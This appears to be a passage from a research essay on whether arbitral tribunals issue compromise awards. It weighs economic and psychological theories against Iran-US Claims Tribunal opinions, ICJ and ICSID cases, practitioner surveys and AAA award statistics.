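A chair who doesn't need a colleague's vote may still want to please the parties. Kapeliuk (2010), in *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, reviews the economic argument for this view before testing it on investment cases. Judges usually have a secure income and are assigned cases at random, whereas arbitrators are paid only if someone chooses them, so they have a reason to protect their reputation with anyone who might choose them again.

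Richard Posner, an American judge and writer on the economics of law, argued that an arbitrator known for favouring one side will become unacceptable to the other, and that demand for the arbitrator's services "will wither". He therefore expected arbitrators to give each side a partial victory. The law professor Alan Scott Rau argued similarly that arbitrators of disputes between unions and employers get repeat business only by keeping the goodwill of both, which may give them an incentive to split awards.

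The argument suits Rau's setting well, because the same union and employer may need an arbitrator repeatedly. The hotel owner and the builder may never arbitrate against each other again, so the next appointment would have to come from other parties, lawyers or institutions, who would first have to learn how the arbitrator decided the hotel case. If they hear only who won, an arbitrator can look balanced without splitting the difference, as the invented arbitrator Marsh did. The incentive might then be to alternate between winners, which is also a fault but does not produce compromise awards.

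Half an award may also fail to please both sides. Supporters of the argument rely on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A builder who expected to pay 10 million may be relieved to pay 5 million. But an owner with proof of a 10 million loss may feel the tribunal has taken 5 million away. Splitting the award protects the arbitrator only if the builder's gratitude, or reduced anger, matters more than the owner's resentment.

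Park replies that successful arbitrators build reputations by respecting what the parties agreed to and by mastering difficult facts and law. He adds that members of a three-person tribunal watch one another, and that someone who shows intellectual integrity can expect better references from colleagues than someone who urges them to disregard the right result. Park limits this reply to complex international cases between sophisticated parties. He says some colleagues have told him privately that arbitrators in union grievance cases sometimes endorse untruthful results to preserve goodwill.

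The point about colleagues is particularly relevant to chairs. Co-arbitrators nominate most ICC presidents, so a chair's next appointment may depend more on fellow arbitrators than on the parties. Colleagues also see the drafts and hear the arguments, which most outsiders don't. However, some might recommend a chair for reasoning rigorously and others for being easy to deal with. Park's reply is plausible, but it assumes that the people making recommendations mostly value good reasoning.

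Kapeliuk objects that earlier theories treated all arbitrators alike. A claimant's first-time appointee and an experienced chair have different audiences and may have different incentives. She examined ICSID awards by tribunals with at least one repeatedly appointed arbitrator, a group that should include people who know how to get reappointed. More than half of the awards dismissed every claim. Repeat arbitrators were also more likely to be part of an all-or-nothing outcome when they presided than when a party had appointed them. Their individual records did not always balance out over time.

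Those results count against the simple theory that arbitrators get more work by splitting awards. But the cases in which repeat arbitrators presided may have differed from those in which a party appointed them. A tribunal normally issues one award for all its members, so comparing the roles partly means comparing different cases. The investors who lost may also have had weak claims.

### Doubt about the right figure

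An arbitrator who needs no votes and wants no more work could still award a middle figure, because it may be the best estimate. Suppose the tribunal has already found the builder liable, and the size of the loss depends on whether the hotel would have kept a large contract with a tour operator. If it would have, the loss is 10 million. If not, it is 2 million. The chair thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the hotel would have kept the contract. The expected value of the loss is:

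0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 million

The loss is most likely 10 million and cannot be 6.8 million. An award of 6.8 million is therefore certain to be wrong, but it can still be reasonable, depending on which errors the chair most wants to avoid.

A chair who wants the best chance of being exactly right should award 10 million. That award also has the smallest average error, 3.2 million, compared with 3.84 million for an award of 6.8 million. But it is sometimes wrong by 8 million, so a chair who is especially worried about large errors might choose 6.8 million, which minimises the average squared error. A chair who follows Mark Kantor's "worth at least" approach would award 2 million, because the owner has lost at least that much on either version of events.

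The applicable law may settle the choice. It might require the owner to prove that the hotel would probably have kept the contract, and then treat that as a fact, so a 60 per cent probability would lead to an award of 10 million. Or it might leave the tribunal to estimate the loss as best it can. Some laws also compensate a claimant for losing a chance, and multiplying by a probability can then be correct.

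Weber and colleagues cite an investment case against Kyrgyzstan in which the tribunal called valuation an "exercise in the art of the possible" and rejected the idea of a single, indisputably correct sum. This is a fair description of many valuations, but Weber and colleagues also cite Alex Lo's complaint that ICSID tribunals seem to take the middle of the two sides' numbers. Unless a tribunal explains its figure, a reader can't tell whether it is an honest estimate or a result of the practice Lo describes.

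Unlike a midpoint, an expected value changes with the evidence. If a new document raises the chance that the hotel would have kept the contract from 60 to 90 per cent, the expected loss rises from 6.8 to 9.2 million, while the midpoint between 10 and 2 million remains 6 million. A chair who still awards 6 million is therefore not using the evidence.

Averaging the arbitrators' figures can be sensible if each has made an honest and separate estimate, since their errors may partly cancel out. It makes much less sense if one of them has picked a figure to help a party.

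A chair usually can't split the difference on liability, because the standard of proof requires a yes or a no. Even if the law permits an award of the expected loss, a common-law chair who thinks breach is 60 per cent likely should award the full 6.8 million, with no further discount for doubt about the breach. If the chair thinks breach is only 40 per cent likely, the owner should get nothing, whereas discounting for doubt would produce an award of 2.72 million. Honest uncertainty about quantum can therefore explain many middling awards, but it can't justify an award to a claimant who has failed to prove liability.

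The parties' figures may also influence an arbitrator who is trying to estimate the loss honestly. Kapeliuk mentions anchoring and extremeness aversion as psychological explanations for compromise. Anchoring means that a number people have just seen tends to affect their own estimate. Extremeness aversion is the tendency to prefer an option when it lies between two others. A chair might start from the owner's claim of 10 million and adjust too little, or reject 8 million because it looks high beside the other proposals. Moving towards a party's figure can be reasonable, since the owner may know things about its business that the tribunal doesn't. It is harder to defend when the owner raises its claim without adding evidence.

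### What would tell the theories apart

The explanations predict different effects when only one feature of a case changes. In the table, "votes" includes a chair's wish for unanimity, and "honest estimate" assumes that the parties' demands contain no new information.

| Change | Votes | Reappointment | Honest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole arbitrator replaces the three-member tribunal | Less compromise | Compromise continues | Middling figures continue |
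| The chair may decide without a majority | Less compromise, unless the chair wants unanimity | Little change | No change |
| The arbitrator plans to retire after this case | Little change | Less compromise | No change |
| Better evidence shows the exact loss | Some compromise may remain | Some compromise may remain | The award moves to the proven loss |
| The claimant demands more without new evidence | Higher award if its appointee also asks for more and the chair wants unanimity | Higher award if the arbitrator wants to give each side a share | No change |

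Parties may choose three arbitrators for larger and more complicated disputes, which are also harder to value. A simple comparison with sole arbitrators could therefore show more middling awards from three-member tribunals even if nobody had bargained for a vote. Comparisons between arbitration rules have the same problem, because parties who choose different rules may bring different disputes.

Comparing unanimous awards with divided ones is also an unreliable test for compromise. If arbitrators make concessions to reach unanimity, unanimous awards should lie closer to the middle. But the clearest cases also produce unanimous awards, and in those the claimant may deserve everything or nothing, so the two effects could cancel out. A separate opinion can be more informative than the amounts awarded, because arbitrators sometimes use one to explain why they joined a majority for a result they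 did not think was right.

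## Cases in which the making of a majority is on record

Arbitrators deliberate in private, but a few have stated publicly that they voted for an award they disagreed with because otherwise there would have been no award. Several of them sat on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. The two governments set it up in 1981, in the agreements that freed 52 American hostages in Iran. It has received more than 3,800 claims and issued more than 800 reasoned decisions, according to *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal’s Jurisprudence*.

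Each government appoints three of the Tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three from third countries. Most cases go to a chamber with one American appointee, one Iranian appointee and a chair from a third country. The Tribunal's rules, taken largely from UNCITRAL's, require a majority, so an award needs two of the chamber's three votes.

The two governments also required the Tribunal to decide every case "on the basis of respect for law". Crook (1989), in *Applicable Law in International Arbitration*, traces the phrase to an 1899 treaty and to the complaint that arbitrators in disputes between states had behaved like negotiators. The Tribunal could decide by general fairness only if both parties to a case agreed, and Crook found no case in which they had. A chamber that struck a bargain over an award would therefore have done so without the parties' permission.

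### Economy Forms: half the damages or no award

Economy Forms, an Iowa company, made metal panels and clamps for moulding concrete. In 1978 Mana, a construction company owned by the Iranian state, ordered about $1.64 million of its products and never paid for them. The goods stayed in the United States, and Economy Forms claimed about $3.08 million for the price, storage and handling charges, and interest. Mana denied owing anything.

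In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. 55-165-1* (1983), the chair, Gunnar Lagergren, and the American appointee, Howard Holtzmann, ordered Mana to pay $1.5 million. Mahmoud Kashani, the Iranian appointee, dissented. The claim ratio and the position in the gap were both 0.49.

In *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983), Holtzmann calculated that Mana owed $2,766,024 and complained that the award was only about half of what the law required. He signed it because "something is better than nothing". Kashani would not join, so without Holtzmann's vote the award would have had no majority and the case would have remained undecided. The hearing had closed four months earlier, and Holtzmann listed seven other cases in which the chamber had finished hearings but not yet ruled.

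Holtzmann gave way to Lagergren by voting for a sum well below his own. It is unclear from the award and Holtzmann's opinion whether Lagergren also changed his figure. He may have thought from the start that $1.5 million was right. He may have preferred $1 million and gone higher to get Holtzmann's signature, as the voting model would allow when only one colleague is willing to sign. In that case, the need for a majority raised the award. Or he may have come down from a higher figure in the hope of persuading Kashani to join him.

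The award does contain a reason on the merits for paying less than the full price. Economy Forms still had the goods, some of them standard items it might sell to other customers. The majority wanted to deduct their resale value but found the company's evidence too general for an exact calculation, so it set a lump sum "equitably". Holtzmann replied that the company had spent more than four years trying to sell the goods through 43 American and 12 foreign offices. He considered the lack of any buyer the best possible evidence that they were worth nothing.

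A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the deduction. The $1.5 million included interest, which the Tribunal often set at 10 or 12 per cent. If it ran at 10 per cent for four years without compounding, the rest of the award came to about $1.07 million:

1.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.10) = 1.07

The goods alone had cost $1.64 million, so on these assumptions the chamber deducted at least a third of their price. That could be a fair allowance for resale, but the majority gave no calculation, so a reader can't tell whether it estimated the goods' value or chose a round number that two arbitrators could agree on.

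Holtzmann objected that judges bound to respect the law should not turn to "equity" when the facts and the law are clear. The Tribunal was not always so strict about damages. In another case that Crook discusses, it described its task as a search for "justice and equity", even where national law might lead to a different result. The lump sum therefore departed less from the Tribunal's practice than Holtzmann implied.

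The $1.5 million award did not placate both sides, if that was its purpose. Kashani wrote beneath it that the parties had never made a contract, and in a later opinion he accused the majority of extreme bias towards Economy Forms.

### Starrett Housing: agreeing to a later date

Six months later, the same three arbitrators divided in the same way over a much larger claim. Starrett Housing, an American company, had been building apartments near Tehran and sought more than $112 million from Iran for taking over the project. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award No. ITL 32-24-1* (1983), Lagergren and Holtzmann found that Iran had expropriated the company's property. They left its value to be decided later with help from an accounting expert.

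Holtzmann disagreed mainly about when the taking happened. The award put it at the end of January 1980, when the Iranian government appointed a manager for the project. In a second *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann* (1983), he argued that Starrett had clearly lost control by the end of July 1979. By then armed men had entered the site, and a government-controlled bank had frozen the project's accounts. He wrote that it would have been easier to dissent, but he joined the award "in order to form a majority" for the finding of expropriation.

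Starrett had argued that the taking might have occurred as early as December 1978. The award instead used the date when the government appointed a manager, the last event in the sequence that Holtzmann described, so the date was not a midpoint. Lagergren kept this late date and still got the vote he needed, because Holtzmann gave up his preferred date to secure a ruling on liability. The concession on record therefore came from the party-appointed arbitrator, not the chair.

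Holtzmann cited the same need for a majority when the chamber issued its final award in the case, in an opinion now on the website of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020).

### Ultrasystems: one chair and two majorities

Ultrasystems, a California company, had supplied computer specialists to Isiran, another Iranian state company. It claimed about $549,000 for unpaid bills and other costs, plus $462,000 for interest it said it had paid on borrowed money. The arbitrators were Nils Mangård, the chair; Richard Mosk, the American appointee; and Jahangir Sani, the Iranian appointee.

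In its March 1983 partial award in *Ultrasystems, Inc. v. Iran*, the chamber of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal went through the claim item by item. It allowed five invoices, worth about $172,000 after deductions, because the evidence showed that Ultrasystems had done the work. It refused $22,790 for an invoice that the company could not prove had existed. It also postponed deciding whether Isiran had already paid some of the other money by cheque.

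Mosk later called his vote for the award a "reluctant compromise vote", cast to form a majority, although a reader of those rulings would probably take them for a partial award on the merits. Detailed reasons for each item therefore do not rule out a compromise among the arbitrators, but Mosk did not identify in his later opinion which items he had conceded.

By December the majority had changed. Mosk dissented from the final award, so the second vote must have come from the Iranian appointee. Mosk (1983), in *Dissenting Opinion of Richard M. Mosk to Final Award*, objected that the chamber had given Isiran another chance to prove that its cheques had cleared, and that Isiran had produced only unauthenticated documents. The majority also awarded Isiran $15,000 in costs, though Isiran had submitted no evidence of what it had spent. Mosk concluded that the real purpose was to take back some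 of the costs that Ultrasystems had won in March. In his view, Mangård had obtained Mosk's vote for the first award and then used the Iranian appointee's vote to undo part of it.

Mangård may have had a more innocent reason. Tribunals often order the losing side to pay costs, and Mosk accepted that Isiran's bank might have honoured the cheques. If Mangård believed the bank had honoured them, he could have thought Isiran deserved its costs for the second stage. Mosk was describing a decision he had just lost, and there is no account from Mangård.

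If the arbitrators in the hotel case vote on each issue separately, a chair who would allow the claim for repairs but not the one for lost bookings can win each vote with a different colleague, without conceding anything to either. If they vote only once, on the whole award, the owner's appointee can refuse to sign one for the repairs alone unless the chair adds something for the lost bookings.

Mosk disapproved of such changing majorities. He wrote in 1988 that they often gave the Tribunal's chairs decisive power, and he thought a chair could use them to dictate a result that no majority supported as a whole. They can also make bargains less reliable, because an arbitrator who concedes a point in the first award may lose in the second what they got in return. But a chair who wants to decide every issue on the merits has less need to bargain if the votes are separate.

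### How often it happened

According to Mosk and Ginsburg (1999), in *Dissenting Opinions in International Arbitration*, arbitrators at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal commonly joined an award in order to form a majority. They cite five of Mosk's own opinions, including the one in Ultrasystems. Mosk also joined to form a majority in Case A11, a dispute between the two governments, although he disagreed with parts of the reasoning and regretted the form of the award. His opinion in that case is on the Tribunal's website (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 2020).

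These opinions don't show how often arbitrators give way to form a majority, because others may have done so without saying so. Mosk and Ginsburg think a separate opinion should set out its author's view of the facts and law without revealing what anyone said in deliberations, unless there was misconduct. An arbitrator who follows that advice can disclose that they voted reluctantly, but not the offers made before the vote.

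The Iranian appointees left less evidence of this kind. Mosk noted in 1988 that they often signed awards as "concurring and dissenting" without specifying which parts they accepted. A reader therefore cannot tell from the signature whether a chair made a concession to one of them.

Accounts also differ on whether a chair could win an Iranian appointee's vote for an award against Iran. Mosk recalled that this happened infrequently, and usually only when the award was far below the claim. A former assistant to Holtzmann, quoted in the data analysis, claimed that no Iranian arbitrator had ever voted to award damages to an American. Mosk's account could mean that chairs lowered awards to attract Iranian votes or, equally, that Iranian appointees joined only when most of the claim was weak.

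Mangård had been told that Iran counted a case as lost if the American side received even one dollar. If the Iranian appointees felt the same way, a chair would have gained little by cutting an award from $2 million to $1 million. The Tribunal was also an unusually hostile setting for compromise. In September 1984 two Iranian appointees physically attacked Mangård on its steps, and the Tribunal largely stopped work for several months.

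The available figures from the data analysis show who won and lost but include no direct count of how often the chairs voted with each side. The analysis excludes settlements, which made up a third of the Tribunal's published decisions.

| Decisions on claims brought by the American side | American side won at least something | Iran won |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including rulings on jurisdiction | 313 | 184 |
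| Final awards only | 145 | 136 |

If Iranian appointees seldom voted against Iran, the chairs must have sided with the American appointees in most of the 145 final awards that the American side won. In the other 136, the American appointee may have agreed that the claim should fail, since Mosk listed several cases in which American members voted against American parties. The chairs as a group were clearly willing to rule for either side. But the table counts a claimant who received a tenth of the claim as a winner, just like one who received all of it, so it does not show how many awards were near the middle.

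### Guinea-Bissau v Senegal: whether a reluctant vote counts

In these Hague cases, a party-appointed arbitrator joined the chair. In an arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal over their maritime boundary, the chair himself voted for the award and then publicly said he preferred a different answer. The two states disagreed in particular about whether a 1960 agreement between France and Portugal, the colonial powers, still bound them.

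In July 1989 the tribunal ruled by two votes to one that the agreement was binding for the kinds of sea area it mentioned, but it did not draw a complete boundary. The president, Julio Barberis, voted with the majority but attached a declaration saying that he would have worded the first answer more fully, and that this would have allowed the tribunal to deal with the rest of the boundary. He seems to have accepted his colleague's narrower answer so that there would be an award.

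Guinea-Bissau asked the International Court of Justice to declare the award non-existent or invalid. It argued, in part, that Barberis, the tribunal's president, had contradicted his own vote in his declaration and that the majority was therefore not real. The dissenting arbitrator had also written that the declaration cast doubt on "the reality of the Award".

The Court upheld the award in 1991. It reasoned that members of international tribunals sometimes vote for a decision although they would have preferred another solution, and that the vote remains valid even if they admit this in a declaration or separate opinion. Schwebel (1991), a judge of the Court, examined the ruling in *The Majority Vote of an International Arbitral Tribunal*. He framed the issue as whether a party can challenge a majority because one of its members "did not support, or fully support" the award. The Court unanimously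 rejected that challenge, and even the judge whom Guinea-Bissau had appointed for the case voted against its position.

By the same reasoning, Holtzmann's vote in Economy Forms would count in full, although he thought the damages were about half of what they should have been. Arbitrators can therefore explain a reluctant vote without invalidating the award. A losing party cannot show that there was no majority merely by proving that an arbitrator preferred another result.

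### Santa Elena: a midpoint without an explanation

In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*, an ICSID case, the suspicion of compromise comes from the figures themselves. Costa Rica had expropriated a large coastal property in 1978 to enlarge a national park. It accepted that it had to compensate the owner, but they could not agree on how much. Costa Rica's appraisal from that year valued the land at about $1.92 million, and the owner's put it at about $6.4 million. In its final award of February 2000, the tribunal settled on $4.15 million, before interest:

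(4.15 − 1.92) / (6.40 − 1.92) = 0.498

The exact midpoint was $4.16 million, about $10,000 more than the tribunal's figure. The tribunal called its figure a reasonable approximation of the land's value in 1978 but published no calculation for it. Interest over more than twenty years brought the total to $16 million.

The tribunal probably did not land so close to the midpoint by chance, but averaging the appraisals is different from trading votes. The arbitrators had to value land as it had been 22 years earlier, and they may have thought that one appraisal was too high and the other too low by about the same amount. A sole arbitrator with the same two appraisals might also have averaged them.

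## Surveys of users and counts of awards

The suspicious figure in Santa Elena cannot show how often tribunals compromise, because it comes from a single award. Researchers have asked lawyers and arbitrators what they have seen, and have used the files of arbitration institutions to compare the sums claimed with the sums awarded. Few of the awards in those files are near half of the claim, although many lawyers believe that arbitrators split the difference.

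### What lawyers and arbitrators report

Shontz, Kipperman and Soma (2011), in *Business-to-Business Arbitration in the United States*, surveyed corporate lawyers for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Weber and colleagues report that 28 per cent of respondents strongly agreed and 43 per cent agreed that arbitrators tend to "split the baby", 71 per cent in all. Another 14 per cent were neutral and 14 per cent disagreed. Boyle and Lewin (2019), in *ADR Does Not Mean Splitting the Baby*, put the number of lawyers at 121. They quote one of the reasons RAND recorded, that arbitrators want repeat business and so avoid upsetting either party.

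The lawyers who used arbitration clauses most often tended to disagree that arbitrators split awards. They may have learned this from experience. But lawyers who believe arbitrators split awards have a reason to keep arbitration out of their companies' contracts, so the frequent users may never have held that belief. RAND did not treat the survey as proof either way. Greenbaum (2015), in *Putting the Baby to Rest*, quotes RAND's conclusion that only further study of awards, "difficult at best", could show whether arbitrators split them.

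The belief that arbitrators compromise seems to deter some companies from using arbitration. Colvin and Pike (2013), in *Beyond Baby-Splitting*, cite a 1997 survey in which 49.7 per cent of general counsel at Fortune 1000 companies gave compromise decisions as one of their reasons for not using it. It may not be the main deterrent, though. Most of RAND's respondents considered arbitration better, faster and cheaper than litigation, and the lack of an appeal was the only drawback that a majority said discouraged its use.

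#### Shares of cases, not shares of people

The figures most often contrasted with RAND's come from Queen Mary University of London's *2012 International Arbitration Survey*. Respondents estimated what share of their own arbitrations had ended in an unnecessary split. The average estimate was 17 per cent overall, 20 per cent among private practitioners, 18 per cent among in-house counsel and 5 per cent among arbitrators.

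The 17 and 5 per cent are shares of arbitrations, though Weber and colleagues wrongly present them as shares of people who reported the practice. A lawyer who had handled ten cases and thought tribunals had split two of them would have answered 20 per cent. The two surveys are therefore compatible, since a lawyer can agree with RAND that arbitrators "tend" to split awards on the basis of a few bad experiences, or none.

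Queen Mary counted a split as unnecessary if a court would probably not have made it in the same dispute. This definition sensibly leaves out partial awards on the merits, but respondents have to compare a real award with an imaginary judgment. A lawyer who has just lost half a claim may overestimate what a court would have awarded.

Wolters Kluwer's *Anti-arbitration* (2012), a commentary on the results, describes a severe mismatch between the people who write awards and the people who pay for them. Arbitrators know what happened in the deliberations and counsel don't, which is a reason to trust the arbitrators' figure of 5 per cent, but arbitrators are also judging their own work. The same survey asked how often tribunals took unjustifiably long to deliver an award. Arbitrators answered 12 per cent, private practitioners 32 per cent and in-house counsel 33 per cent. Arbitrators reported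 fewer faults than users on both questions, so the difference in their answers about splitting may have little to do with splitting in particular.

The groups were also describing different cases and differed in size. Of the 710 respondents, 53 per cent were private practitioners, 26 per cent were arbitrators and only 10 per cent, or about 70 people, were in-house counsel.

Queen Mary's next survey, published as PwC's *Corporate choices in International Arbitration* (2013), went only to in-house counsel, 101 of whom completed it. According to Weber and colleagues, 13 per cent found arbitration poorly suited to their industry because arbitrators avoid clear-cut decisions. The figure is lower than RAND's partly because it leaves out anyone who thinks arbitrators split awards but still finds arbitration suitable. Cost and delay were the main complaints among those who thought arbitration unsuitable.

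#### Construction disputes

Thomson and Orman (2021), in *Inside the "Black Box"*, combined three American surveys about construction disputes. They ran one, of 231 arbitrators, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) ran the other two, one of 970 advocates and one of about a thousand people in the industry. The wording of the answer options varied a little between surveys.

| How often arbitrators make compromise awards | People in the industry | Advocates | Arbitrators, on their own awards |
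|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Often or usually | 25% | 21% | 2% |
| Sometimes or half the time | 29% | 45% | 1% |
| Rarely or seldom | 17% | 24% | 27% |
| Never | 17% | 9% | 70% |

Only 40 of the industry respondents had taken part in a construction arbitration, so the first column mostly reflects arbitration's reputation. Advocates, who had seen cases themselves, were less likely to answer either "always" or "never". Experience seems to have moderated their opinions without removing the suspicion that arbitrators compromise.

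The last column shows that about 96 per cent of arbitrators chose "seldom" or "never". Thomson and Orman misread it as showing that arbitrators seldom or never split awards "96.4% of the time". Three in ten admitted that they at least occasionally based an award on the amounts claimed. That rose to four in ten when the question was about compromising in close cases instead of taking a strict view of the proof and the law. These admissions carry some weight, because arbitrators have no obvious reason to invent them.

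More recent surveys have mostly covered other topics. Queen Mary University of London and White & Case's *2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025) has chapters on enforcement, efficiency, public interest and AI, but none on compromise awards. In 2022 RAND began another survey of lawyers, Pace and Smith's *2022-2023 Survey of Attorney Perceptions of Business-to-Business Arbitration*, which was open to people with no experience of business arbitration. If it repeats the question about splitting, its results will again mix answers based on experience with answers based on reputation.

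### What the counts found

Most counts of awards come from the AAA or use its files. The AAA charges fees to administer arbitrations and may lose business if it gets a reputation for split awards. Boyle and Lewin, who both work there, write that its figures "can be used to refute objections to using arbitration". This interest is a reason to look closely at how the AAA groups and labels its figures, though not to think they are false.

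Weber and colleagues collected the older studies. Soia Mentschikoff reported in 1961 that half of the American awards she reviewed gave one side everything. In the rest, she thought, arbitrators had reached the total "in a judicial manner", by striking out items of damage that the facts or the law did not support. Few others who measured the size of awards also considered why some were partial.

The AAA's 1992 study covered 4,233 domestic awards, and about 10 per cent of them fell roughly midway between the parties' positions. The other results are hard to use because, as Weber and colleagues give them, they contradict each other. Tribunals supposedly allowed the claim in full in 40 to 60 per cent of cases, yet awarded at least 80 per cent of it in only 25 per cent. The "40 to 60" may originally have described the middle range of awards and been copied into the wrong line.

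The later counts are easier to compare. Stephanie Keer and Richard Naimark studied international awards from AAA files in 2001, and Colvin and Pike studied employment cases that the AAA closed in 2008. The AAA published its own counts in 2000, 2007 and 2018. Some shares in the table are sums or differences of published shares.

| Count | Sample | Low awards | Middle awards | High awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
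| AAA, 2000 | 4,479 domestic awards | 42% received 0–20% of the claim | 28% received 21–80% | 30% received 81–100% |
| Keer and Naimark, 2001 | 54 international awards | 17 received nothing | 18 received part | 19 received everything |
| AAA, 2007 | 111 international awards | 31% received 0–20% | 28% received 21–80% | 41% received over 80% |
| Colvin and Pike, 2013 | 440 employment cases | 62.5% of claimants lost | 15.6% received 20–80% | Over 80% was the next most common result after nothing |
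| AAA, 2018 | 2,547 business cases | Over 37% received 0–40% | 5.5% received 41–60% | Nearly 57% received 61–100% |

In Keer and Naimark's sample, the mean award was 50.53 per cent of the claim and the median was 46.66 per cent. Drahozal points out that the awards cluster at nothing and at the full amount claimed, which produces a mean near the middle without systematic splitting.

The 18 partial awards in that sample deserve a closer look, because only they could be compromises in the ordinary sense. Their average follows from the published figures, if the 19 full awards count as 1 and the 17 losses as 0:

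(54 × 0.5053 − 19) / 18 ≈ 0.46

When arbitrators awarded part of a claim, they awarded a little under half of it on average. But individual awards ranged from about 10 to 90 per cent, so the average doesn't show that they habitually awarded half.

#### How the AAA defines a clear win

The 2018 study is the largest count of business cases, apart from the AAA's older domestic ones, and defenders of arbitration often quote its finding that 5.5 per cent of awards gave 41 to 60 per cent of the claim. If awards were spread evenly between nothing and the full claim, about 20 per cent would fall in that range, so awards near half the claim are uncommon in these files.

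Boyle and Lewin go further and report that 94.5 per cent of awards favoured one party or the other. They get this number by counting every award outside the middle range as a win. If the hotel owner claims 10 million, they count an award of 4 million as a win for the builder and an award of 6.1 million as a win for the owner. Both awards fit well with Richard Posner's prediction that arbitrators would give each side a partial victory.

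The AAA's earlier studies used narrower groups. In both 2000 and 2007, 28 per cent of awards fell between 21 and 80 per cent of the claim. That is well below the 60 per cent an even spread would give, but much more than 5.5 per cent. Boyle and Lewin don't give the shares needed for the same calculation for the 2018 study.

The results also look different without the claimants who received nothing. Many of them presumably lost on liability, so the tribunal never had to choose an amount. Among the 37 claimants in Keer and Naimark's sample who received anything, 19 got the full amount they claimed and 18 got part of it. In the 2007 count, about half of the claimants who received anything got more than 80 per cent, about a third got between 21 and 80 per cent, and the rest got less. Partial awards are fairly common among these claimants, but awards close to half the amount claimed are rare.

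#### Counts by outside researchers

Greenbaum, then a law student at Yale, randomly sampled more than 400 confidential commercial awards and concluded that compromise was insignificant. He found that compromise was somewhat more common in disputes between two companies than in disputes with a consumer, but still rare. Former judges were no less likely to compromise than other lawyers. RAND's respondents had expected a judicial background to matter, since some thought industry experts were less accustomed than judges to making hard decisions.

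Colvin and Pike worked from AAA files with the AAA's help but did their own analysis. They found that awards, measured as a share of the claim, formed a U shape, with most cases at the two ends. They had expected arbitrators who split awards to produce a single hump in the middle. Where the employer had written the arbitration procedure, only 17 of the 196 cases with a usable ratio of award to claim fell between 20 and 80 per cent. Partial awards were more common where an employee had negotiated an individual contract, at 26 per cent of the claims brought by employees.

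They also looked for two less obvious kinds of compromise. An arbitrator might give a losing employee a token sum instead of nothing, but complete defeats were too common for that to be a general practice, and few of the awards were very small. An arbitrator might also balance wins between the two sides over time, a possibility that Drahozal raises too. Employees won 24.7 per cent of the claims they brought under employers' procedures and 64.6 per cent of those under individual contracts, neither of which is close to half. But these figures combine all arbitrators, so some arbitrators could still have alternated between winners. Only a record of each arbitrator's cases would show this.

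When claimants asked for more than $500,000, the U shape disappeared. An award of nothing was still the most common result, but the next most common was less than 20 per cent of the claim, and larger shares were progressively rarer. Colvin and Pike conclude that arbitrators are less willing to grant large claims in full. Claimants may also have inflated these claims more, in which case low awards could be correct on the merits. The all-or-nothing pattern found in hundreds of smaller cases therefore cannot be assumed to hold for large ones.

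The American Arbitration Association's more recent *2024 B2B Dispute Resolution Infographic* (2025) covers how cases ended and how much the parties claimed, but not the share of each claim that arbitrators awarded.

### Where the claim ratio misleads

All of these counts compare the award with the claim and ignore the respondent's figure. That works in the original hotel case, where the builder says it owes nothing. Suppose instead that the builder admits owing 4 million of the 10 million claimed, and the tribunal, unable to decide, awards the midpoint:

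(10 + 4) / 2 = 7 million

The position in the gap is exactly 0.5, but the claim ratio is 0.7, so the AAA's method would classify an exact split of the difference as a clear win for the owner.

This doesn't take an unusual case. If *r* is the respondent's figure divided by the claim, the claim ratio of an award at the midpoint is:

(1 + *r*) / 2

If the respondent concedes more than a fifth of the claim, *r* is above 0.2 and the midpoint is above 60 per cent, so an exact split falls outside the AAA's middle range.

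A counterclaim has the opposite effect. If the builder denies the claim and demands 4 million for unpaid work, its figure is −4 million and the midpoint is a payment of 3 million to the owner, or 30 per cent of the claim. Parties to the AAA's business cases made about $6 billion of counterclaims in 2024, compared with $21.3 billion of claims. Boyle and Lewin do not explain how the 2018 count treated counterclaims.

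Inflated claims can make an honest award look like a split, but they can also hide a real split. If an owner lost 10 million, claims 20 million and receives 5 million because the tribunal wanted to placate the builder, the tribunal has halved the proper award. A count of awards would record this as a claim ratio of 0.25 and a win for the builder.

| What happens in the hotel case | Award | Claim ratio | In the 41–60% range? | Compromise award? |
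|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder admits 4 million and the tribunal takes the midpoint | 7 million | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| The builder counterclaims 4 million and the tribunal takes the midpoint | 3 million | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| The owner lost 10 million, claims 20 million and gets half its loss | 5 million | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| The owner proves 5.5 million of repairs and fails on everything else | 5.5 million | 0.55 | Yes | No |

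The 5.5 per cent is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the share of compromise awards, because some awards in the middle range are right on the merits and some compromises lie outside it. Weber and colleagues accept that amounts alone cannot show whether a tribunal split the baby. The counts they rely on therefore cannot fully support their claim that the practice is a myth.

#### Many issues in one total

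A claim is often a bundle of separate items, and the claim ratio pools them. Imagine that the hotel owner has ten unrelated items worth 1 million each, and an even chance of proving each one. The tribunal decides every item strictly, all or nothing. The chance that the owner wins four, five or six of them is:

(210 + 252 + 210) / 1,024 ≈ 0.66

Two-thirds of such awards would fall between 40 and 60 per cent of the claim, even though the tribunal never compromised on anything. A tribunal that traded items so that each side won five would produce similar totals.

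Disputes over liability make awards near the middle less common. If all ten items depend on whether the builder broke the contract, and the owner has an even chance of proving that as well, half of the awards are zero and only about a third lie between 40 and 60 per cent. The counts show far fewer than a third in that range, so the typical AAA case is evidently not like ten independent coin tosses. It may depend on one or two issues, such as whether a customer owes on an invoice. If the AAA included cases in which the respondent did not appear, awards against those respondents would also count as clear wins.

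A U-shaped count therefore partly reflects the nature of the disputes. A tribunal can't easily award half of an unpaid bill when the only question is whether the goods arrived. The pressure to compromise, if it exists, should be greatest in cases with many items or a difficult valuation, but a general count mixes these with simple cases.

Researchers could learn more from the amounts awarded if they recorded both sides' final figures for each item and calculated where the award fell between them. A cluster of awards at the exact midpoint would be hard to explain on the merits, because there is no reason for the evidence to favour that figure. Grouping the results into wide bands, such as 41 to 60 per cent, would hide such a cluster.

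### Disputes that never reach an award

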